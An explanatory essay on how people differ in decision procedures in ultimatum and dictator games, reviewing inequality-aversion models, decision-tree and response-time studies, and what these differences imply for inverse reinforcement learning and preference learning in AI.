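# Differences in decision procedures between people, and what they mean for preference learning

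## Preferences, decision procedures and what inverse reinforcement learning assumes

Preference learning is the attempt to work out what people want from what they choose. Economists do it when they estimate how much someone cares about fairness from how they divide money. Computer scientists do it when they infer someone's goals from a record of their actions, often so that an AI system can pursue those goals for them. Both have to assume something about how people turn what they want into choices, and they usually assume that everyone uses the same procedure.

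Suppose an experimenter gives two strangers 1,000 points, worth real money, to share. One proposes to keep 800 and give the other 200. The other can accept, or refuse and leave both with nothing. Anna, who receives this offer, weighs the value of 200 points against her dislike of ending up 600 behind. The dislike is stronger, so she refuses. Marc gets the same offer from somebody else and considers only whether he would get at least as much as the other player. He wouldn't, so he refuses too.

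Anna and Marc responded to this offer in the same way, so their choices don't show whether they want different things or decide in different ways. If the offer were raised to 300, they might choose differently, because Anna might now find the points worth the annoyance while Marc's check still comes out "no". A researcher who sees only the choices, and who assumes that everybody weighs things up as Anna does, will conclude that Marc minds unfairness much more than she does. That may be true, but he may instead have decided without weighing anything.

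A person's preferences are what they want, usually written as a utility or reward function, which gives every outcome a number. Their decision procedure is the series of steps they follow to turn preferences and information into a choice.

### Three games about dividing money

Anna and Marc are responders in an ultimatum game, which Werner Güth and colleagues made famous in 1982. A proposer offers a division of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, the money is divided that way; otherwise both players get nothing. Each plays once, anonymously, so neither has a reputation to protect or a later favour to hope for. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount. A proposer who cared only about money and expected the same of the responder would offer the smallest amount the rules allow.

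Proposers in ultimatum games rarely make very low offers. In *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), the economists Fehr and Schmidt pooled 875 offers from nine experiments. Of these, 71% were between 40% and 50% of the money, and fewer than 4% were below 20%. Responders often rejected the low offers. Even in an Indonesian experiment where the sum was about three months' income for the players, 57% of offers were between 40% and 50%.

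In a dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the split, so a purely selfish dictator would give nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Distributive Justice and Empirical Moral Psychology* describes a 1994 experiment by Robert Forsythe and colleagues in which 21% of dictators gave nothing, another 21% gave half, and nearly everyone else gave something in between. Fehr and Charness (2024), in *Social Preferences*, put the average gift at around 20% of the money, while two meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many others) cited in the encyclopedia entry found averages of 28% and 30%.

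All of these figures are lower than the roughly 40% that responders typically get in the ultimatum game, and fear of rejection is the obvious explanation for the gap. In another experiment described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul Straub and Keith Murnighan told some proposers that the responder would not know how much money there was to divide. The average offer out of $10 fell from $4.05 to $3.14. A proposer's offer therefore depends on both the proposer's preferences and their beliefs about what the responder will accept. Responders and dictators don't have to guess how someone else will react, so their choices are clearer evidence about preferences.

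In the mini-ultimatum game, the proposer picks one of two fixed divisions instead of naming any figure, and the responder can see both. The unchosen division should make no difference to a selfish responder, who cares only about their own points. But *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game* (Hertwig, Fischbacher and Bruhin, 2012) points out that earlier experiments had found at least some responders take it into account. An offer of 800:200 looks mean when the alternative was 500:500, and much less so when it was 1,000:0. Responders can compare the four payoffs in several ways or ignore most of them, so the game leaves a good deal of room for decision procedures to differ.

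### One formula for everybody

Why do people turn down free money? Fehr and Schmidt's answer was that some people dislike inequality, and dislike it more when they are on the losing side. They wrote this as a utility function. For two players, where x is a person's own payoff and y the other player's, it is:

U = x − α · max(y − x, 0) − β · max(x − y, 0)

A player's utility is their own payoff minus either α for every point by which they fall short of the other player or β for every point by which they are ahead. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that α is at least as large as β, and that β lies between zero and one, since a person with a β of one would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead.

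Anna now decides by comparing the values of accepting and rejecting. Accepting 200 out of 1,000 puts her 600 behind, so it is worth 200 − 600α to her. Rejecting leaves both players with zero, so it is worth zero. She therefore rejects if α is greater than one third. In general, a responder rejects any share of the money below α/(1 + 2α). With an α of 0.5 that threshold is a quarter, so the responder rejects 200 points and accepts 300. With an α of 1 it is a third. The threshold approaches a half as α grows but never reaches it.

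A dictator's choice depends on the other number, β. Giving away one point leaves a dictator with one point less and narrows the gap by two, so it raises the dictator's utility whenever 2β is greater than one. A dictator with a β above 0.5 therefore keeps giving until the shares are equal, and one with a β below 0.5 gives nothing. That prediction is wrong for most of Forsythe's dictators, who did neither. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledged this and suggested changing the model so that each extra point of advantage bothers people more than the last. People would then give until the remaining gap no longer bothered them enough to give more.

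This framework represents differences between people with two numbers, α and β, which are both zero for a purely selfish person. To match the ultimatum results, Fehr and Schmidt assumed a population in which 30% of people have an α of 0, 30% an α of 0.5, 30% an α of 1 and 10% an α of 4, which would mean that 70% of responders reject an 800:200 split. They similarly spread β over 0, 0.25 and 0.6. In their model, everyone computes the same function and picks the option that scores highest, and they stated explicitly that they were not relaxing the assumption of rationality.

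Many researchers have since estimated the two numbers from data. Nunnari and Pozzi (2022), in *Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates*, combined 289 estimates from 40 articles and found an average α of 0.467 and an average β of 0.331. A responder with that α would reject any offer below about 24% of the money. But around 40% of the α estimates were zero or negative, and a negative α describes someone willing to pay to put the other player further ahead.

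Marc refuses whenever he gets less than the other player, so he would refuse 490 points out of 1,000. For that refusal to maximise his utility under the formula, his α has to be above 24.5, about six times the highest value that Fehr and Schmidt assumed for anyone. If he also refuses 499 points, it has to be above 249. No finite α reproduces his rule exactly, but a large enough one will match his choices on any list of offers that an experimenter is likely to try. The dataset will therefore record Marc as extraordinarily envious.

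This isn't necessarily a mistake. Marc may really want, above all, not to come off worse, in which case the huge α describes him well enough. Similarly, when responders were found to react to the division the proposer passed over, economists added a term for the proposer's kindness, with its own weight. With enough terms, the weigh-and-add procedure can fit a lot of behavior, but some results are still hard to explain. John List found in 2007 that 71% of dictators gave something when they could only give, but 35% did when they could also take a dollar from the other player, and 10% when they could take up to five. People with a fixed preference for more equal outcomes have no reason to stop giving when an option to take is added.

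### Difference in degree, difference in kind

Economists would defend the formula as an "as-if" model, one that fits people's choices without describing how people make them. Anna chooses as if she had multiplied 600 by 0.5, though few economists would claim that she does the sum in her head. Some psychologists and economists think this approach gives up too much. Hertwig and colleagues complain that it leaves the process of deciding inside a black box, and they propose writing down the steps instead. In one of their candidate procedures for the mini-ultimatum game, the player first checks whether her payoff is above zero, and rejects the offer if it isn't. She then checks whether her payoff is at least as large as the other player's, and accepts if it is. If it isn't, she checks whether it is at least as large as what she would have got from the other division, and accepts if it is and rejects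 if it isn't.

This rule is lexicographic, meaning that a person following it checks criteria one at a time and stops at the first that settles the choice. It has no weights and involves no trade-offs between criteria. A responder who follows it and is offered an equal share never looks at the unchosen division.

People might differ in degree or in kind. They differ in degree if everyone takes in the same information and combines it by the same steps but with different weights, and in kind if some people go through different steps altogether. *How to Model Heterogeneity in Costly Punishment* (Fischbacher, Hertwig and Bruhin, 2013) shows how hard the two can be to separate, using the example of a person who looks selfish. A responder who accepts every offer in an experiment may have no interest in the other player's payoff and never look at it, or she may look, mind a little, and accept anyway.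 A responder with an α of 0.05 would accept 200 points out of 1,000 and would start refusing only below about 45. Unless the experimenter makes offers that low, her choices will match those of somebody who never looked.

Sometimes no set of offers could distinguish two decision rules from people's choices alone. Fischbacher and colleagues cite work by Bergert and Nosofsky, who compared a lexicographic rule with a weigh-and-add rule on a different task, judging which of two things scores higher on some measure. In their general forms, the two rules gave mathematically identical predictions about how often people would choose each option, but they predicted different response times. A person who stops at the first decisive criterion should finish some questions sooner than others, while a person who always adds up every criterion should take about the same time on each. This is why much of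 the evidence that people use different kinds of decision procedure comes from how long they take or where they look. The Swiss experiment by Fischbacher and colleagues, for instance, sorted responders into four types by their choices and then compared their response times.

The distinction between differences in degree and differences in kind is also less clear than the definitions suggest. Fischbacher and colleagues point to a study of gambling choices in which people fell into two groups, one treating probabilities roughly as a statistician would and the other overweighting rare events. They regard the groups as deciding in qualitatively different ways. But the groups emerged as two sets of values in one formula, and a sceptic could fairly call that a large difference in degree. Clusters alone do not show that each group has its own procedure.

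### What inverse reinforcement learning takes for granted

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the form of preference learning that has received the most attention in AI. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores outcomes, and the machine learns behaviour that earns a high score. In IRL, the machine instead observes somebody's behaviour and infers what reward function could have produced it. Inferring the reward function is more useful than copying the behaviour because the reward function should carry over to new situations. If the game changed so that Anna's answers to the ten offers no longer applied, a machine that had inferred her reward function could still use it to work out what she wanted.

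*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) models a person as a reward function R and a decision procedure p, which it calls a planner. The planner takes in a reward function and produces behaviour, and it contains all of the person's rationality, biases and shortcuts. The machine observes only this behaviour, p(R), and has to recover R from it, which is a bit like being told that two numbers multiply to 12 and having to name one of them. The paper proves that behaviour alone cannot determine R, even for an observer who knows everything a person would ever do.

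The usual way out is to fix p in advance. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, puts the assumption in everyday terms: the person acts effectively to get what they want. In its strictest form this means that people always pick the best option, which no real dataset will bear out, since people slip. So researchers commonly use the softmax choice rule, also known as Boltzmann rationality. The probability that a person chooses option a is

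P(a) = exp(λ · U(a)) / Σ exp(λ · U(b))

where the sum runs over all the available options b, and λ sets the amount of noise. When λ is zero, the person picks at random. As λ grows, the person comes closer and closer to always picking the best option. Suppose Anna has an α of 0.5 and a λ of 0.01. Accepting 200 points is worth −100 to her and rejecting is worth 0, so she rejects 73% of the time. Offer her 300 and accepting is worth +100, and she rejects 27% of the time. Small mistakes are common under this rule and expensive ones are rare, which seems a reasonable description of somebody who is trying to do well and sometimes fails.

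The standard model of pairwise comparisons, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, has the same form. Developers of language models now use it to learn from people who have judged which of two answers is better. It gives each answer a score r, and the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))). This is the softmax rule for two options, with the noise parameter absorbed into the scale of the scores. A rater might always reject the answer with a factual error and consider style only to break a tie. The Bradley-Terry model can represent this rater only as someone who weighs accuracy against style and gives accuracy an enormous weight.

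The softmax rule allows for error only as random noise, which averages out over enough observations. Marc turns down 490 points every time, so his refusals don't average out, and each one raises the probability that a softmax learner assigns to his wanting to refuse. Mindermann and Armstrong point out more generally that people depart from rationality in systematic ways, and that these repeated departures distort the inference. Some researchers have responded by building particular biases into p, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead, and estimating them along with the reward function, but this helps only with biases that someone has already identified.

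Do people differ in kind or only in degree when they make choices like these, and if they differ in kind, does that matter for a machine that is trying to learn what they want? Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, concluded from a mathematical analysis that even a very mild mismatch between the procedure a learner assumes and the one people use can lead to very large errors about the reward function. Whether the mismatch matters in a given case depends on what the machine is for. If it only has to predict how Marc will respond to 800:200 offers, it can assume he decides the way Anna does and be right every time. But suppose it has watched him refuse 490 points, has settled on an α of 25, and must now choose for him between 490 points with the other player getting 510, and 100 points each. It will pick 100 points each.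 Whether Marc would want that depends on whether he really hates being behind that much or just uses a quick test for turning down offers.

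## A Swiss ultimatum experiment that found four types of responder

Seventy students from two universities in Zurich played a series of mini-ultimatum games while a computer timed their answers. The economists Urs Fischbacher and Adrian Bruhin and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig wanted to know whether responders differ in kind or only in degree. They reported the experiment in both a journal article (Fischbacher et al.) and a book chapter (Hertwig et al.). They concluded that the students fell into four types, and that the types probably went through different steps to reach a decision.

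Each student played 12 games. As responder, a student saw a table of four numbers, showing what each player would get from the division the proposer had chosen and what each would have got from the other one. The student then clicked to accept or reject. Students answered for both of the proposer's possible choices in each game before learning what any proposer had done, which made 24 decisions each, in random order. Afterwards the researchers drew a few games at random and paid students for those, at 2.50 Swiss francs per 100 points, so turning down 200 points could cost a student about four dollars.

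Seven of the 12 games included the division 800:200, where the proposer gets the larger amount. Each of the seven paired it with a different alternative, such as 500:500, 200:800 or 200:200. If the unchosen division matters to responders, they should respond differently to 800:200 from game to game.

The students also played the same 12 games as proposers and as dictators, whose splits the other player could not reject. Fear of rejection made a large difference here too. When the choice was between 800:200 and 500:500, 69% picked the equal split as proposers, but only 37% did as dictators.

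### Four checks on an offer

Hertwig and colleagues describe four criteria that a responder might apply to an offer. The simplest is positive payoff, which requires only that the responder get more than zero. A purely selfish player needs no other criterion. Status, which Fischbacher and colleagues call fairness, requires that the responder get at least as much as the proposer. Kindness requires that the responder get at least as much as they would have got from the division the proposer passed over.

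The researchers devised the last criterion, which they call "mirror". The responder asks whether they would have made the same offer in the proposer's place. A student who would have taken 800 and left 200 has little reason to object when someone else does. Unlike the other criteria, this one depends on who the responder is, so it can't be worked out from the four payoffs alone. To apply it, the researchers used the choices each student made as a dictator. They also tried the student's choices as a proposer, but these did not help predict what the student rejected, presumably because proposers are partly guessing what responders will accept.

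Students rejected 3% of the offers that passed both the status and the kindness checks, 6% of those that failed on status alone, 5% of those that failed on kindness alone, and 30% of those that failed on both. The jump to 30% seems to come from people who reject only when an offer fails both checks, but much of it might instead be due to the size of the gap between the two shares, because all six of the offers that failed both checks were 800:200. No student saw a smaller gap that also failed both, such as 600:400 when the proposer could have chosen 500:500. The same problem affects the researchers' analysis of response times.

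### Sorting the students into classes

Thirty of the 70 students accepted all 24 offers. Fischbacher and colleagues treated them as a separate type and sorted the other 40 with a finite mixture model. This kind of statistical model assumes that a population contains a small number of types, and fitting it to people's choices gives estimates of what each type is like and who belongs to it.

Within each type, the model gives the probability that a student rejects an offer as

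P(reject) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z = k + a · unfair + b · unkind + c · mirror

Each of the three variables is 1 if the offer fails that check and 0 if it passes. Each type has its own constant k and weights a, b and c. For the largest type, the estimates were k = −18.59, a = 15.58, b = 2.05 and c = 0.38. A fair offer leaves z far below zero, so a student of this type practically never rejects one. An unfair but kind offer gives a z of −3.01 and a 5% chance of rejection. If the offer is also unkind, the chance rises to 28%, and if the student also would not have made that offer, it rises to 36%.

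Nobody knows in advance which student is of which type. The computer therefore looks for the weights and the type sizes that make everyone's answers, taken together, as probable as possible. It maximises

ln L = Σᵢ ln Σ_c π_c · f(θ_c; xᵢ)

where π_c is the share of students who are of type c, θ_c is that type's set of weights, and f is the probability of student i's answers if the student has those weights. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular student belongs to each type: multiply the type's share by the probability of the student's answers under that type, and divide by the same product summed over all the types.

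Suppose there were only two types, one making up 30% of students and rejecting 800:200 offers 95% of the time, the other making up 70% and rejecting them 35% of the time. A student who rejected all seven 800:200 offers would have a more than 99% chance of belonging to the first type, while a student who rejected four of the seven would have about a 1% chance. A few decisions can separate people well if the types behave differently enough, and in the Swiss data 90% of the students had a probability above 90% of belonging to the type they were assigned to. The researchers chose the number of types using a criterion that rewards clear separation, and it favoured three.

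z is a weighted sum, and the softmax rule for two options converts it to a probability. Sorting the students this way therefore means assuming that all 40 add up the same considerations and differ only in the weights.

Adding the 30 who never rejected anything gives four classes. Fischbacher and colleagues call the first the "always-accept type"; the other three names are not theirs:

- 30 always-accepters.
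- 9 strict rejecters, who turned down 800:200 almost every time and accepted almost everything else.
- 19 conditional rejecters, who accepted every offer that gave them at least as much as the proposer and turned down 800:200 about a third of the time.
- 12 students in a mirror group, whose rejections were scattered over many kinds of offer and tracked only what they had done themselves as dictators.

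Fischbacher and colleagues give the rejection rate for each class and each offer. The always-accepters rejected no offers. For the 800:200 offer, the rates were as follows.

| Division the proposer passed over | Strict rejecters (9) | Conditional rejecters (19) | Mirror group (12) | All 70 students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200:200 | 67% | 16% | 25% | 17% |
| 500:300 | 100% | 32% | 25% | 26% |
| 200:800 | 89% | 37% | 42% | 29% |
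| 600:400 | 89% | 32% | 50% | 29% |
| 400:600 | 100% | 26% | 67% | 31% |
| 500:500 | 89% | 37% | 67% | 33% |
| 800:500 | 100% | 47% | 50% | 34% |

Students were twice as likely to reject 800:200 when the proposer could have given them 500 at no cost as when they would have got 200 either way. Fehr and Schmidt's formula contains only the payoffs of the chosen division, so it cannot produce this difference.

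The mirror group behaved more oddly. Half of its members rejected 100:600, which put them 500 points ahead, when the proposer could have chosen 400:500. Two thirds rejected 200:200 when the proposer could have chosen 800:400, which would have been better for both players. Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, a responder would need a β above 1.2 to refuse 100:600, but they ruled out values above one. One reviewer suggested that these students were punishing choices they found unreasonable by common standards. Fischbacher and colleagues tested a version of this idea and found that it explained little.

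Hardly anyone seems to have been like Marc, who refuses whenever he gets less than the other player. Only one of the 70 students rejected 800:500. The alternative in that game was 800:200, so most of them may have been relieved to be offered 500.

### Four decision trees

Hertwig and colleagues then wrote a procedure for each class in the form of a "fast and frugal tree", a lexicographic rule whose criteria are yes-or-no questions. They borrowed this form from a tree that models how doctors decide whether a patient with chest pain needs the coronary care unit.

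Take a responder who receives 800:200 when the proposer could have chosen 500:500.

A student who follows the selfish tree looks at her own payoff, sees that 200 is more than zero, and accepts without looking at the other three numbers.

A student who follows the priority tree checks positive payoff, status and kindness, in that order. The offer passes the first check but fails the other two because 200 is less than both 800 and 500, so she rejects it.

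The priority+1 tree is the same up to this point, but instead of rejecting right away, a student who fails the kindness check asks whether she would have chosen 800:200 herself. If so, she accepts, and if not, she rejects. Since 63% of the students chose 800:200 over 500:500 as dictators, many people following this tree would accept the offer.

A student who follows the mirror tree checks that her payoff is above zero and then asks what she would have done, without considering status or kindness. She may therefore reject offers that everyone else accepts. If the proposer picks 200:200 over 800:400, a student on the priority tree sees two equal payoffs and accepts, but a student on the mirror tree very probably rejects, because 96% of dictators chose 800:400.

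Hertwig and colleagues report that the selfish tree correctly predicts 100% of the decisions in its class, the priority tree 95%, the priority+1 tree 88% and the mirror tree 67%. The selfish tree could hardly have scored lower, since its class consists of the people who accepted every offer, and no offer was zero. People in the other classes still accepted most offers, so the other trees' scores need to be compared with the results of predicting "accept" every time. Based on the rejection rates in the chapter, that prediction would be correct for 72% of decisions in the priority class, 89% in the priority+1 class and 71% in the mirror class.

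The priority tree is an improvement over no tree, and the other two are slightly worse than no tree. When the priority+1 tree leads to "reject", students in that class rejected the offer only 46% of the time. The mirror question carries some information, since students in the mirror class rejected 43% of the offers they would not have made and 17% of those they would have. But a yes-or-no rule based on that difference gets a third of their decisions wrong, and the researchers acknowledge that other criteria or randomness may affect the decisions.

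In Fehr and Schmidt's formula, any α between one third and one leads a responder to reject every 800:200 offer and accept all the others in this experiment. With this one parameter, the formula correctly predicts about 96% of the nine strict rejecters' decisions, based on the rejection rates that Fischbacher and colleagues published, compared with about 94% for the priority tree. Their choices alone therefore give no reason to think that these nine people were working through a checklist.

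Hertwig and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the trees after seeing the choices and sorting the students, and that they had too little data to set some aside to test the trees. They also say that the trees treat a tiny shortfall like a huge one, even though a small loss of status is presumably less likely to make anyone reject. The case for different procedures therefore depends on the response times, which the researchers had not used to sort the students or build the trees.

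### What the trees predict about time

Hertwig and colleagues assumed that each extra check takes time, and drew three predictions from this.

They expected students on the selfish tree to be the fastest, because these students need only one number. A utility model can make the same prediction with the small extra assumption that someone whose α and β are both zero has a shorter calculation, with nothing to multiply and subtract.

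They expected students on the mirror tree to take longer than students on the priority tree, because imagining their own choice in the other role means looking at all four payoffs and then deciding what they prefer. A utility model doesn't predict this by itself, but its defenders could accommodate it by supposing that some preferences are more complicated and take longer to evaluate.

Hertwig and colleagues also expected the same student to take longer over some offers than others. A student using the priority tree can stop after comparing two payoffs if the offer is equal, but has to go further if it isn't. Most of their case rests on this prediction. They argue that someone who evaluates every term in a utility function before choosing should take the same time whatever the offer.

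In the article, the same three researchers concede part of this. A person who dislikes being behind might first notice whether she is behind, and do the subtraction only if she is. She would then be slower on unfair offers than on fair ones, as the trees predict, even though she was still weighing and adding. But this kind of utility model would not produce a further delay within the unfair offers that depended on whether they were also unkind.

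### How long the students took

The four classes did differ in speed. Fischbacher and colleagues report geometric means, which are less affected than ordinary averages by occasional very slow answers (one took 56 seconds). The always-accepters averaged 2.6 seconds, the strict rejecters 3.5, the conditional rejecters 4.1 and the mirror group 5.2. All the differences were statistically significant except the one between strict and conditional rejecters.

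In the chapter, Hertwig and colleagues give arithmetic means, which are higher. The same 30 always-accepters average 3.5 seconds, and all the other students together average 5.2. The numbers 3.5 and 5.2 therefore appear in both texts with different meanings.

By the arithmetic measure, students on the selfish tree were faster than the rest, as predicted. They never rejected an offer, and rejecting tends to be slow, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only acceptances. The other students still took 5.0 seconds. Students on the mirror tree averaged 6.2 seconds and those on the priority tree 4.2, and this gap also remained when the researchers left out rejections.

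The times within each class are less clear. Students in the priority class took 3.5 seconds when an offer passed the status check and about 5 seconds when they had to go on to kindness. But this class had only six members in the chapter's analysis, and a utility model can also explain the difference, because it is between fair and unfair offers. Among the 21 students in the priority+1 class, going on to the kindness check raised the time from 4.5 to 4.7 seconds, which could easily be chance. When they went on to the mirror question, they took 6.1 seconds, and that difference was unlikely to be chance.

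The extra 1.4 seconds are the study's best evidence for a sequence of checks, but the narrow choice of offers makes them hard to interpret. Students reach the mirror question only when the offer is 800:200, so the extra time might come from the additional question or from something about that offer. The class was seriously divided only on 800:200, with about 40% rejections, and people may take longer over a close call even if they all decide in the same way.

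One result in the article is harder to explain with the trees. A student who accepts fair offers at the first comparison never learns whether they were kind, so kindness should not affect how long she takes over them. Yet the 19 conditional rejecters took about 12% longer over fair offers that were unkind than over fair offers that were kind. The delay was larger for unfair offers, at about 25%, and Fischbacher and colleagues count this difference in favour of the trees, although a strict stopping rule predicts no delay at all for fair offers. Perhaps some of these students checked kindness first, as Hertwig and colleagues suggest when they discuss the weak result for the priority+1 class, or perhaps they looked at everything and found some offers easier.

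An earlier study by Daria Knoch and colleagues had found that people take longer to reject an ultimatum offer than to accept it, and had explained this by the effort of overriding self-interest. Another explanation is that people following the trees can reject an offer above zero only after reaching the last question, so their rejections come late. Fischbacher and colleagues found that more than 70% of the extra time for rejections disappeared after they accounted for which class a student belonged to and what sort of offer it was. Some of the extra time remained, and Hertwig and colleagues found that rejections were slower even among decisions that had reached the final question. They concluded that both explanations were partly right.

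These are all differences between averages, and individual times varied widely. Whether an offer was unfair, unkind or one the student would not have made explained between 1.4% and 7.2% of the variation in (logged) response times within a class. This is unsurprising, because students got faster with practice, from 8.7 seconds on the first decision to 2.4 on the last. The offers came in random order, which keeps practice from distorting the averages, but nobody could tell which question a student had stopped at from the time she took over a particular offer.

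### The always-accepters

In the selfish tree, the simplest account of anyone in the experiment, the 30 always-accepters consider only their own payoff, so the other three numbers should have no effect on them. This would also be the clearest example of a difference in kind.

Unfairness and unkindness indeed had no detectable effect on how long these students took. But they took about 18% longer to accept offers they would not have made as dictators, a larger effect than in any other class, including the mirror group. The chapter's arithmetic means are 3.9 seconds for those offers and 3.1 seconds for the others. Students who look only at their own payoff cannot tell whether an offer is one they would have made.

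Fischbacher and colleagues describe this as "a moment of soul-searching", and Hertwig and colleagues suggest that even selfish players have other impulses, which they consistently override. Soul-searching is doubtful because nearly two thirds of the offers in question, according to Hertwig and colleagues' table of decisions, gave the responder at least as much as the proposer. A selfish dictator wouldn't choose 200:800 when 800:200 was available, so these students may simply have been surprised when somebody else did. Under either explanation, at least some of them looked at more of the payoffs than the selfish tree uses. They may have looked and accepted anyway, as somebody with a very small α would.

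Crosetto and Güth (2021), in *What are you calling intuitive?*, suggest that people often settle on a rule while reading the instructions and then apply it, which also lets them answer quickly. They had 24 people each respond to 240 offers inside a brain scanner, with two seconds per answer. Proposers had offered 1, 3 or 5 euros out of either 11 or 19. A responder who refused lost the offered money, but the proposer still kept their share, so refusing only expressed displeasure.

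Four of the 24 accepted practically everything, and they were again the fastest, at about 450 milliseconds against 630 to 675 for the other groups. Eleven others regularly refused the one-euro offers and were quicker to refuse than to accept, at 653 milliseconds against 711. Under Hertwig and colleagues' trees, refusals should be slower, because they come at the very end. Crosetto and Güth found that, for one-euro offers out of 19, the more often people had accepted at the start, the longer they later took to refuse. On their reading, people answer faster when the answer fits the rule they came in with, and the number of criteria has little effect on speed.

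A new tree with an early exit to rejection would fit those eleven, but this also shows how easily a researcher can fit a tree to data after seeing them. A rule settled in advance would explain the always-accepters in Zurich just as well as a single glance at one payoff would. A student who had decided during the instructions to accept every offer would hardly need to look at the payoffs.

### Loose ends in the two accounts

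Nine strict rejecters are little evidence for a separate type, and Fischbacher and colleagues note that none of the weights they estimated for this class was statistically significant, probably because it is so small. The three classes of students who sometimes rejected have 9, 19 and 12 members in the article but 6, 21 and 13 in the chapter. Both texts describe the same 70 students and the same 30 always-accepters, so at least three of the other 40 changed class between the two analyses, which is a large change for a class of six or nine. The general pattern is the same in both, but a student's class should not depend on the write-up if it describes how that student decides.

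The two accounts also differ on the order of the roles. According to the chapter, everybody responded to offers first, then played as proposer, then as dictator. According to the article, half the students began as proposers. The order matters for the mirror criterion because a student who has already been a proposer can compare an incoming offer with what she remembers doing. If she responded first, she had to imagine what she would offer, and she may later have chosen as a dictator with her own rejections in mind. In that case, some of the agreement between her rejections and her dictator choices would arise because she made the later choices fit the earlier ones.

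The researchers worried that making 24 decisions in a row might lead people to use shortcuts they would never use in a single game. They replied that the easiest shortcut was to accept everything, and more than half the students didn't do that. This is a reasonable reply, but students who cared about the other player might still have used a different shortcut.

### What the response times can support

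Spiliopoulos and Ortmann (2017), in *The BCD of response time analysis in experimental economics*, reviewed the use of response times in experiments of this sort. They placed the Swiss study under what they call the costly-information-search hypothesis, which holds that people who care about others are slower because they have more to look up. They also discussed several rival explanations. Fairness might be instinctive, in which case people who care about others should be faster. People might slow down when they feel torn, so that the purely selfish and the purely generous are both quick and those in between are slow. Or response time might mostly reflect how hard a choice is for a particular person.

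These explanations can also be true together. Someone might have a quick, generous instinct and still take longer overall because she had to read the other player's payoff first. Spiliopoulos and Ortmann warn that because so many combinations are possible, response times alone often can't identify a decision procedure. They recommend also recording other data, such as what information people look up.

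Fischbacher's later work gives some support to the idea that people slow down when they are torn. Chen and Fischbacher (2015), in *Cognitive Processes of Distributional Preferences*, had 105 people make 64 choices each about how to divide money between themselves and two others. In half of the choices, the person deciding got the same amount either way, so only their views about the other two could matter. The researchers used the same kind of mixture model to sort people by these choices. People took longer when the things they cared about favored different options, and longer still when the two options were close in value to them. About nine people in ten tended to take longer over harder choices.

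We would expect that pattern if everybody gathers evidence for each option until it reaches a threshold. Chen and Fischbacher say so, but they still thought that people differ in their decision procedures. People who usually chose the selfish option did so relatively quickly, while those who seldom chose it were relatively slow when they did, even after the researchers controlled for how difficult the choice was. They took this to mean that selfishness is intuitive for some people and requires deliberation from others. They acknowledged that they had measured difficulty for each type, not for each person, so difficulty may still explain some of the effect. The effect would also fit Crosetto and Güth's idea that people are quick when they do what they usually do.

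Fischbacher, Hertwig and Bruhin, two economists and a psychologist, say in both texts that they did not fully agree about what they had found, but they don't say who held which view. One view is that the trees and the utility models are compatible, because the utility function describes what people choose and the tree describes how they might get there without calculating utilities. The other view is that the two compete, and that a tree is the better theory if it predicts choices equally well and also predicts decision times.

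In the article they also suggest a change that would help the utility models. Perhaps a person takes inequality into account only some of the time, with a probability that rises with how much she minds it. Someone with a large α would nearly always compare her payoff with the proposer's, while someone with a small α would do so only occasionally. The second person would usually decide quickly but sometimes slowly, and she might accept every offer. Fischbacher and colleagues say that their data can't rule this out, but they worry that such a flexible model would fit past choices better than it predicted new ones. If the suggestion were right, the always-accepters and the strict rejecters would go through different steps on most offers, but only because they have different values of α.

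## One model of choice that predicts dictator and ultimatum decisions

Different values of α might therefore be enough to make one student quick and another slow. Sequential sampling models describe how this could happen, by assuming that a person collects noisy evidence about two options and chooses as soon as the evidence for one reaches a threshold. In *A Common Mechanism Underlying Food Choice and Social Decisions*, Krajbich, Hare and colleagues (2015) used a model of this kind, with settings from experiments on food choice, to predict how other people would divide money. They assumed the same procedure and settings for everybody. Their predictions were close for both choices and response times, which is the strongest evidence from these games that people share a decision procedure.

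### From evidence to a choice

Suppose Anna is a dictator who can either keep 80 points and give 20, or split the 100 points equally. In the model she keeps a running total, which starts at zero and moves up with evidence for the selfish option and down with evidence for the equal one. If the total reaches +1 she takes the selfish option, and if it reaches −1 she takes the equal one. Every millisecond it changes by

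0.65 · d · [(difference in her payoff) + 0.3 · (difference in the other player's payoff)] + noise

The terms before the noise make up the drift, which is the average change in the total per millisecond. The selfish option gives Anna 30 points more and the other player 30 points less, so the bracket is 30 − 9 = 21. The multiplier d converts money into evidence. Krajbich and colleagues adjusted it to the size of the payoffs in each experiment, since choices shouldn't depend on whether a screen shows francs or centimes. For payoffs of around 100 points, d is 0.00002 and Anna's drift is about 0.00027. The noise in one millisecond is typically 0.02, more than seventy times as large.

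The total therefore wanders, often in the wrong direction. But the noise tends to cancel out over hundreds of milliseconds, while the drift keeps adding up. Anna's total reaches the selfish threshold first about 80% of the time, and she takes 2.2 seconds on average to decide. The model adds 355 milliseconds for everything other than deciding, such as pressing the button.

The numbers 0.65 and 0.3 come from eye-tracking. In the food experiments, an item counted for 0.3 of its value while the person was looking at the other item. Someone who looks at each option half the time therefore counts each at (1 + 0.3)/2 = 0.65 of its value on average. Krajbich and colleagues guessed that people would discount another person's money as much as food they weren't looking at, so they gave it a weight of 0.3 as well. They admit that the match may be a coincidence. When they later estimated the weight from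 choices in their four money tasks, they got 0.21, 0.32, 0.33 and 0.31.

For a responder in an ultimatum game, the plus sign in the bracket becomes a minus, because someone who gives up money to deprive the proposer must count the proposer's gain as a loss. An offer of 4 francs out of 20 is then worth 4 − 0.3 · 16 = −0.8 to her, and an offer of 6 is worth 6 − 0.3 · 14 = 1.8. An offer of 23% of the money is worth zero to her. The average α in Nunnari and Pozzi's meta-analysis implies almost the same figure, 24%.

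Nothing in the food data implies this change of sign. The researchers added it because they knew that people reject low offers. They carried over the decision procedure and the size of one weight from food to money, but they had to supply the fact that people value a proposer's money differently from a receiver's.

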